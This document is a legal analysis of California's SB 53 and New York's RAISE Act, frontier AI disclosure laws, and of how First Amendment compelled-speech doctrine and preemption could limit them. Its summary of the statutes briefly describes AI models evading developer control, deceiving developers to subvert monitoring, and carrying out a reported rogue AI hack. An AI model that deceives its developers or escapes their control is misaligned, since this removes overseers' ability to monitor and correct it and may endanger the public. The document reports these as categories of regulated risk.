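# Constitutional and Preemption Limits on US State Laws That Compel AI Disclosures

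## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and which federal rules could limit them?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies, assess their models' catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to a state office. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The RAISE Act (for Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly disclosure laws. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach or lets an official block a release because the model looks too dangerous.

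Both acts are meant to give the state information that only the developer has, such as what a model could do in testing before its release or what went wrong when the company used it in-house. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislatures may entrench bad policy if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Both legislatures found that the major developers already publish safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information.

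Making a voluntary practice a legal duty raises federal legal questions, because a disclosure law compels companies to speak, sometimes about things they consider secret or matters of opinion, and because these companies sell the same models in every state.

### Which companies the acts cover

The two acts share most of their definitions. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer", which faces the heavier duties, is one that had gross revenues above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds.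 It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California's law, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are out of date.

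Both acts turn on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
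- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer has to report using the state's categories of danger, even if its own are quite different.

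### What developers must publish

The central duty of a large frontier developer is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"). The framework explains how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

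Both laws specify the subjects a developer's framework must cover but let the developer decide what to say about them. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives a regulator more room to call a vague document deficient. In both states, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so companies have some reason to promise little.

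Every frontier developer, large or not, must also post a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer can meet this requirement with a system card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a model, if it includes all the required information.

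Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Neither act requires state approval before a redaction, so the developer initially decides what to redact and the state can contest that decision afterwards.

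Both acts also restrict developers' voluntary statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

### What developers must report in confidence

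Some of the most sensitive material goes only to a state office, which is the Office of Emergency Services in California and a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

Large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A California developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, but in New York the office must agree to the change. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill required confidential filing instead and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

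Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

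What qualifies is narrower than the name suggests. The acts list four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

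Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only type of incident that counts without actual harm. Lawmakers added the harm requirement to certain categories by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September 2026 that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener called this a mistake.

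Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from both states' public-records laws. The New York exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use summaries filed under section 1421 when section 1422 requires them. Someone seeking the records might try to exploit the error. Officials in both states can still share exempt material within government. California's attorney general or emergency office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security when doing so. New York's office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies, and may consider those risks but does not have to. Each state will publish anonymized, aggregated figures on incidents every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

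### Enforcement, and what each state adds

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. Both states' penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misses a deadline for reporting an incident breaks the law but does not face them.

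New York goes further than SB 53 in two ways. First, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's contacts and its principal owners (holders of 5 percent or more if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held), and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day. The statement doesn't have to cover safety, but filing it is a condition of doing business, and SB 53 has no such condition. Second, the office may write rules and may consider adding reporting or publication requirements, so New York's list of duties could grow without a new statute.

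New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that the Department of Financial Services had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It also reported that Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

California's law adds protections for whistleblowers. Developers may not prevent employees responsible for managing critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. Developers must also notify these employees of their rights, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

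Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. The act closely follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies one large difference, a mandatory audit by an independent third party. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the state attorney general can enforce them.

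### Public or confidential, fact or judgment

Much of the constitutional argument depends on whether each duty requires the developer to speak to the public or only to a state office. It also depends on whether the developer must report a fact, such as an event that has happened or a test it has run, or give a judgment about what might happen.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Fact or judgment |
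|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Mixed: current practice, resting on judgments about future risk |
| Basic release report | All frontier developers | The public | Fact |
| Risk summaries in the release report | Large frontier developers | The public | Mostly judgment, with facts about testing |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | State office, in confidence | Mostly judgment |
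| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | State office, in confidence | Mostly past fact |
| Ownership and contact statement (New York only) | Large frontier developers | State office, which publishes a list of filers | Fact |

The sorting is rough because one disclosure can contain both facts and forecasts. A summary of an assessment, for example, will usually include a fact such as "we ran this test and the model scored 40 percent" and a forecast such as "the model therefore poses no catastrophic risk." An incident report mostly describes past events, but to report a deceptive model, the developer has to conclude that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The framework is the hardest to classify because its description of the company's own procedures is factual, but its thresholds for dangerous capability make sense only as predictions about harm.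 The table omits the ban on false statements because that ban doesn't compel anyone to speak.

The risk summaries in the release report look the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because developers must publish a contestable judgment in terms the state has chosen. The basic release report and the confidential account of a past incident look much safer.

### Where federal law comes in

States can pass laws like SB 53 under their police power, the general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their people. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. A challenger therefore has to identify a federal rule that limits the state's power. There are four main candidates. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, which is speech that the government requires a person or company to make, and the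 limits are stricter for some kinds of speech than for others. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, which can include trade secrets, by appropriating or destroying it. The dormant commerce clause, a rule that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, forbids states to discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly. Finally, under preemption, valid federal law displaces state law.

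Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them. The clause determines which law prevails in a conflict but gives Congress no new power. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it exercises a power the Constitution gives Congress and regulates private actors rather than states. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress authorized the agency to issue it.

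Courts recognize three kinds of preemption. In *express* preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. *Field* preemption applies without such a statement when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress has left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for failing to carry federal immigration papers on this ground. *Conflict* preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court found such an obstruction in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). It blocked a state-law claim that a car should have had an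 airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

SB 53 addresses some possible conflicts with federal law. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The preemption clause adds little, since the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it. A more useful provision, also in New York's RAISE Act, lets the state office designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's and treat compliance with that standard as compliance with the state duty. SB 53 also lets developers redact from published documents whatever federal law forbids them to reveal. That permission does not cover reports to a state office, so a conflict would remain if a federal secrecy rule barred a developer from telling the office about an incident.

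### How a court tests such a law

A company that objects to a disclosure law usually sues the official who enforces it before being fined. It typically sues in federal court and asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide whether the court grants the injunction, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. The court is predicting the outcome from an early record, so the final judgment can go the other way. Appeals from federal courts in California go to the Ninth Circuit and those from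 New York to the Second, and neither court's decisions bind the other.

The company must also choose between an as-applied challenge, which seeks protection for one party in its particular circumstances, and a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general. Facial challenges are harder to win. Outside the First Amendment, the challenger ordinarily has to show that the law has no valid applications. In speech cases, the challenger only has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts because they had not made that comparison across each law's full range of applications. In a facial challenge to SB 53's risk summaries, a court would have to examine what the law requires of every large frontier developer,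 including those whose system cards already contain the same information.

If a court strikes down one duty in either act, the others may survive. State law governs this question, called severability, for state statutes. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically and functionally separable, and whether the legislature would have enacted the rest without it. New York courts put most weight on what the legislature would have wanted. Both acts contain severability clauses, and New York's applies even to a single "clause" or "sentence". Incident reporting would be easy to preserve, since it hardly depends on anything else in either act. The safety framework would be harder to separate, because the release report summarizes assessments made under it and one of the bans on false statements concerns compliance with it. But a court could still strike only part of the framework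 duty, which requires developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A judge who found only the publication requirement unconstitutional could strike it and still require the developer to write a framework and follow it.

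## What tests do courts apply when a law makes a company speak?

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its choice to speak, so a law that makes a developer publish a risk summary regulates speech. Courts call such a law "content-based" because the state decides what the speaker has to talk about, and they presume it is unconstitutional. The state ordinarily has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. This test is called strict scrutiny, and few laws pass it.

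In the leading modern case, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against two notices that California required pregnancy centers to post. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that virtually every disclosure law makes someone convey a particular message, so the majority's approach, taken literally, could endanger much of securities and consumer protection law. The majority replied that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Disputes over disclosure laws are therefore mostly about whether a law fits an exception to strict scrutiny.

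One exception covers laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, such as the rule that a doctor must get a patient's informed consent before operating. The Congressional Research Service notes that speech and conduct can be hard to tell apart, and that the Supreme Court has not often used this exception to uphold a law. The exception would probably not help a state defend a duty to publish, but it might help defend SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its own safety framework, since following a framework is conduct.

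A court first decides whether the compelled speech is commercial. If it is not, the court applies strict scrutiny. If it is, the court decides whether the disclosure qualifies for a lenient test known as Zauderer review. Most courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial disclosures that do not qualify.

| Test | When a court applies it | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The compelled speech is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
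| Intermediate scrutiny | The speech is commercial but does not qualify for Zauderer review | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Zauderer review | The speech is commercial, purely factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own product or service | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

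The state carries the burden of proof under all three tests. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), a company seeking a preliminary injunction first has to make a colorable claim that the law infringes its First Amendment rights, and the government then has to justify the law. The company can therefore show that it is likely to win by pointing to gaps in the state's evidence. California lost part of *NIFLA* because it had no evidence that women mistook unlicensed centers for medical clinics, though the Court left open the possibility that California would find some later in the case.

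### Is the speech commercial?

The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement with a price. The Supreme Court also used a looser definition in its 1980 opinion in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (reproduced by Teaching American History), which covers expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience.

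Many documents fit neither definition neatly. The Free Speech Center's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp. (1983)* describes a condom manufacturer that wanted to mail material including informational pamphlets about contraception and venereal disease, despite a federal law prohibiting unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. The Court found that the pamphlets were commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. No single feature was enough on its own, though the Court said that a document need not have all three to be commercial speech. The company still won because the ban failed intermediate scrutiny.

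The *Bolger* factors were designed for voluntary speech and fit compelled speech badly. A developer usually has no economic motive to publish a report it would rather not write, and a legal duty to post a document does not make it an advertisement. A challenger can argue that a mandatory safety report has only one of the three features, the reference to a product. The state can answer that the report informs people deciding whether to buy or use the product, so it is part of the commercial exchange whatever its format.

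Courts have reached different conclusions about whether compelled disclosures are commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, contrast two rulings. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated reports on content moderation as noncommercial. In *xAI v. Bonta* (March 2026), a district judge treated summaries of training data as probably commercial. They suggest that judges are more cautious about disclosures that imply a product is harmful than about those that only explain how it works, though no court has made this a formal rule. The classification often decides the case, because the state has to defend its law under strict scrutiny if the court finds the speech noncommercial.

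### Why some disclosures get lenient review

The lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers would not distinguish from fees. Ohio reprimanded Zauderer for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld the reprimand on that ground.

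The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. Unlike a ban, a disclosure rule also adds to that information. The Court therefore required only that Ohio's rule be reasonably related to preventing deception. Ohio did not have to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means or that its rule addressed every part of the problem. In the same decision, the Court struck down Ohio's ban on illustrations in lawyers' advertisements because the state had no evidence that ordinary enforcement against misleading pictures would fail.

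*NIFLA* made the lenient test harder to pass. The Supreme Court said a disclosure must address a harm that is more than hypothetical and must be no broader than reasonably necessary. California's notice for unlicensed centers met neither requirement. A center with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court also objected that the rule covered a center offering pregnancy tests but not a business across the street selling nonprescription contraceptives. That objection is hard to reconcile with *Zauderer*, where the Court had said a state may address a problem piecemeal. A developer could make the same objection to SB 53, whose heavier duties depend on revenue and so exempt a smaller company with an equally capable model.

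Intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson*, which concerned a New York order banning promotional advertising by an electric utility. When a state restricts commercial speech, a court first asks whether the speech is misleading or concerns illegal activity, in which case the First Amendment does not protect it. Otherwise the state must prove that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary.

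States often fail to prove the second point, that the law advances its goal. In the Ninth Circuit's *Junior Sports Magazines Inc. v. Bonta* (2023), California defended a ban on gun advertising that appeals to minors. The court accepted that preventing gun violence is a substantial interest, but the state admitted that it knew of no minor who had unlawfully bought a gun in California. The court held that a state can rely on common sense only when the link between the law and its goal is so obvious that evidence would be almost unnecessary. Tushnet's *dct strikes down California's new recyclability law on vagueness/1A grounds* (2026) describes a similar result from July 2026. California had restricted the use of recycling symbols, partly to improve recycling, but the evidence suggested that the law would send more material to landfill.

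Both of those laws restricted advertising, and a judge might demand less evidence for a law that requires disclosure. But if a state had to defend an AI disclosure law under intermediate scrutiny, it would need more than a plausible account of how publication makes people safer. That requirement is hard to meet when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened.

### How *NIFLA* revived the word "uncontroversial"

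In *Zauderer*, the Court described Ohio's required statement as "purely factual and uncontroversial" but did not make clear whether a disclosure must fit that description to receive lenient review. *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) reports that other courts had looked only at whether a disclosure was true.

*NIFLA* changed this in a challenge to a California law. The law required licensed clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and to give them a county telephone number. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* review because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

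The Court then found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted low-income women to know about its programs, yet it had exempted most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that served them. It could also have advertised the programs itself. States now regularly face this second argument because a government can nearly always publish what it wants the public to know. The argument is weaker when only the company has the information, as with a developer's unpublished test results.

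The Court did not define "uncontroversial". A disclosure might be controversial because its subject divides people politically, experts dispute the facts, or the company objects to the message. Fowler's *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* called the standard unsettled, and the Ninth Circuit has since relied on each of these meanings in product-warning cases.

### Cell phones, acrylamide and glyphosate

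Berkeley required shops to warn cell-phone buyers that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra could expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. In *CTIA* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance. The majority found each sentence of the notice true. It noted that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already required manufacturers to put the same information in their manuals, and that shops could add their own comments. It read *NIFLA* as a case about forcing a clinic to take sides in a heated political controversy, and concluded that a true statement does not become controversial just because it relates to a controversial issue.

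CTIA's best argument was that the notice left a misleading impression. The FCC had set its limit about 50 times below the level that harmed laboratory animals, and had said that exceeding it was not necessarily unsafe. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought the majority had missed that the notice as a whole implied that carrying a phone in a pocket is dangerous. The majority sided with Berkeley, but in 2020 a district court held that federal law preempted the ordinance.

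The next two cases concerned Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". One chemical on California's list is acrylamide, which forms when people fry, roast or bake certain foods. The state added it in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats and mice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it a likely human carcinogen, but the National Cancer Institute found no consistent evidence that eating it raises people's risk of cancer.

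In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning for food. It held that the scientific disagreement made the warning controversial, even without a political dispute. It also found the warning misleading, because shoppers would take "known" to mean that the food increased their own risk, while California had conceded that it did not know whether acrylamide causes cancer in humans. The court considered the law burdensome because a business that wrote a more careful warning risked a lawsuit and penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The district court held the warning requirement unconstitutional in its final ruling on 2 May 2025, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Trial Court Strikes Down California's Prop 65 Acrylamide Warning Requirements*.

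The dispute over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was more one-sided. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the EPA and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere disagreed. California rewrote its warning several times during the litigation. The last version dropped the word "known", reported both the international agency's view and the EPA's contrary view, and said other authorities had reached conclusions similar to the EPA's.

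The Ninth Circuit also rejected that version in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The majority accepted that each sentence might be true, but held that the warning as a whole suggested that glyphosate was unsafe. The majority thought the warning still took one side of an unresolved scientific debate and made companies convey a message they fundamentally disagreed with. It also found the word "risk" misleading, because the international agency had assessed only the *hazard*, meaning whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, and not the *risk*, meaning how likely cancer is at the levels people encounter. The warning then failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have put the information on its own website or paid for an advertising campaign.

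The Ninth Circuit distinguished this case from *CTIA* by what the companies had to say. Berkeley had made shops repeat an undisputed federal requirement, while California was making sellers repeat a disputed scientific finding. That difference is real, but the court had also changed its method. It now judged the overall message, as Friedland had urged in the dissent it cited.

Judge Mary Schroeder dissented from the glyphosate ruling and would have sent the newest warning back to the trial court to check its accuracy. She and several outside groups also cautioned that a broad reading of "controversial" would reward companies for manufacturing scientific disputes. The majority acknowledged the concern but saw no sign of a manufactured dispute in this case, where most of the scientific authorities supported the companies. It did not explain how a court should tell a manufactured dispute from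 a genuine one.

### Does Zauderer review apply only to deception?

Courts also disagree about which laws qualify for lenient review. Some apply it to factual disclosures that a state requires for many reasons, including public health, while others apply it only to disclosures that correct advertising that would otherwise mislead people. An AI safety disclosure would usually qualify only under the broader view, because its main purpose is to reduce danger, not to correct an advertisement.

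The D.C. Circuit adopted the broad view in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), when the full court upheld mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *CTIA*, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Supreme Court had mentioned deception in *Zauderer* because the case happened to involve it. The Supreme Court's reasons for lenient review, above all the value of facts to consumers, apply equally well to disclosures with other purposes.

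The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had reached this position earlier. In 2001 it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury, although nobody claimed that the unlabeled products deceived buyers. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), it upheld a rule that made chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants objected that the rule singled out calories as the most important fact about food. The court answered that the city could choose which facts to require if its choice was rational.

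This approach would favor New York in a challenge to the RAISE Act, at least for the act's factual disclosures. But the Second Circuit does not consider consumer curiosity alone enough to justify compelling speech. The calorie case also came nine years before *NIFLA*, so a challenger would argue that the court must now examine more closely whether a disclosure is controversial.

Supporters of the narrow view rely on the wording of *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court stated its rule in terms of "preventing deception of consumers", repeated that language in a 2010 case about advertising by bankruptcy lawyers, and has upheld disclosures under the test only in cases about misleading advertising. Several Ninth Circuit judges have objected to extending the test further. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, voted to uphold the meat labels as a D.C. Circuit judge but wrote separately that history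 and tradition do not support a free-wheeling power to compel commercial disclosures. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit read *NIFLA* as supporting a broader view, because the majority in *NIFLA* had said that it was not calling long-accepted health and safety warnings into question.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether lenient review extends beyond deception. CTIA asked it to, but the Court declined to hear the case in December 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTIA*. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow view as a minority position that could unsettle many disclosure laws if it gained support.

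The D.C. Circuit took a middle position in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). A federal rule required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had helped finance armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state, in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on their own websites, that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". *American Meat Institute* required the panel to accept that the government's purpose could go beyond preventing deception. But the panel limited lenient review to advertising and labels at the point of sale, which excluded these reports. It also found the required phrase controversial because it implied that a company bore some moral responsibility for the war. The rule failed intermediate scrutiny because the government had no good evidence that the disclosures would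 reduce the violence.

The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, but a developer challenging either state's law would find it useful. Like the conflict-minerals reports, safety frameworks and transparency reports are documents that companies post on their websites, and they resemble those reports more than a calorie count on a menu.

### Two sentences about a model

Suppose a state required developers to put two sentences on the page where they sell access to a model. One would give the number of computing operations used in training, and the other would say that the model is dangerous. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires either sentence.

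Both sentences would probably count as commercial speech, since they describe a product at the place where the company sells it. If the state instead required them in a separate public report, the developer would have a stronger case for strict scrutiny, especially of the sentence about danger, which is an opinion on a matter of public debate.

A requirement to publish the computing figure has a good chance of surviving *Zauderer* review. The figure is a fact about the developer's own product, and the developer has to estimate it anyway to find out whether its model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold. People disagree about how well computing power predicts danger, but under *CTIA* a connection to a controversial issue does not make a fact controversial. A court that took the narrow view would still refuse lenient review unless the developer's advertising was misleading without the figure. If the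 court refused, the state would need evidence that publishing the figure directly advances public safety. The developer could reply that the state would learn just as much from a confidential filing.

A requirement to say that the model is dangerous would almost certainly fail. "Dangerous" could mean that the model might cause harm under some conditions or that it is likely to. The same ambiguity between hazard and risk was one reason the glyphosate warning failed. Experts also disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and the developer would have to disparage its own product. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would point out that the state could publish its own warning. That alternative would also weaken the state's case under strict scrutiny, even though preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest.

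The state could not easily fix the sentence by attributing the judgment to the law. California tried this with a warning that glyphosate was "listed as causing cancer pursuant to the requirements of California law", but the district court found that it gave consumers essentially the same message as the earlier warning. A sentence stating that the model meets California's definition of a frontier model because its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it would be much closer to the notice that survived in Berkeley.

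## Why did X Corp. defeat California's content-moderation reporting law?

X Corp., which owns the social network X (formerly Twitter), won because the Ninth Circuit decided that the reports the law required were not commercial speech. The law therefore had to survive strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that it could. The law made companies describe their own practices under headings the state had chosen, as SB 53 does, so the case is an obvious starting point for anyone challenging that act.

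### What AB 587 required

California's governor approved the reporting law, *Assembly Bill No. 587* (AB 587), on 13 September 2022. It applied to social media companies with gross annual revenues of at least $100 million. They had to post their terms of service publicly and, twice a year, send the state attorney general a report on those terms and on how they moderated content. According to the California Attorney General's *AB 587* page, the office has to put each report in a searchable public repository.

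The reporting section, which appears in full in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), named five categories of content: harassment, foreign political interference, hate speech or racism, disinformation or misinformation, and extremism or radicalization. Lawmakers added the distribution of controlled substances after X sued. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined each category, give any definition, and describe any existing policies meant to address that category.

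The company also had to supply statistics on flagged posts, including how many it had flagged as belonging to a category, how many it had acted on, and how many it had removed, demonetized or made less prominent. It had to count how often users had viewed and shared the posts it acted on, how often users appealed, and how often it reversed its decisions. It had to break the figures down by category, by type of content and media, and by who or what had flagged each post and acted on it, such as an employee, a user or AI software.

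A company that omitted or misrepresented required information faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. When setting the amount, a court had to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply.

AB 587 did not require a company to adopt any of the categories or remove any posts. A platform whose terms did not mention disinformation could say so in its report. California relied heavily on this point, and the two courts that heard the case drew opposite conclusions from it.

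### The district court's view: facts about existing policies

X sued on 8 September 2023, bringing claims based on free speech, the dormant commerce clause, and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms' moderation decisions. Judge William Shubb denied a preliminary injunction on 28 December 2023.

Shubb conceded that the reports did "not so easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech", because they were not advertisements and companies had no particular economic reason to write them. He used Zauderer review anyway, following the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied it to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida social media laws.

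The state easily met that test. Shubb found the reports purely factual because a company only had to identify policies it already had. Relying on *CTIA*, he also found them uncontroversial despite their connection to divisive subjects. X objected to the burden, but Shubb answered that the relevant burden under *Zauderer* is the one on speech, not merely the cost of compliance.

Shubb also had to find that California had a substantial interest in the disclosures. His order, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the interest "more than trivial" because content moderation is a topic of public concern. That helped the state on one part of the test but complicated its position on another, because the First Amendment most strongly protects speech on topics of public concern.

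### Why the Ninth Circuit said the reports were not commercial speech

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reversed Shubb's order on 4 September 2024, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. X's appeal did not challenge the duty to post its terms of service, so only the report was in dispute. The panel focused on the three clauses about the named categories, which required definitions, existing policies and statistics.

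Before reaching the merits, the panel had to decide whether X could bring a facial challenge to these clauses under *Moody*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier. The panel thought the question was simple because every covered company faced the same disclosure requirement. Even a company that had chosen not to define hate speech would have to reveal that choice.

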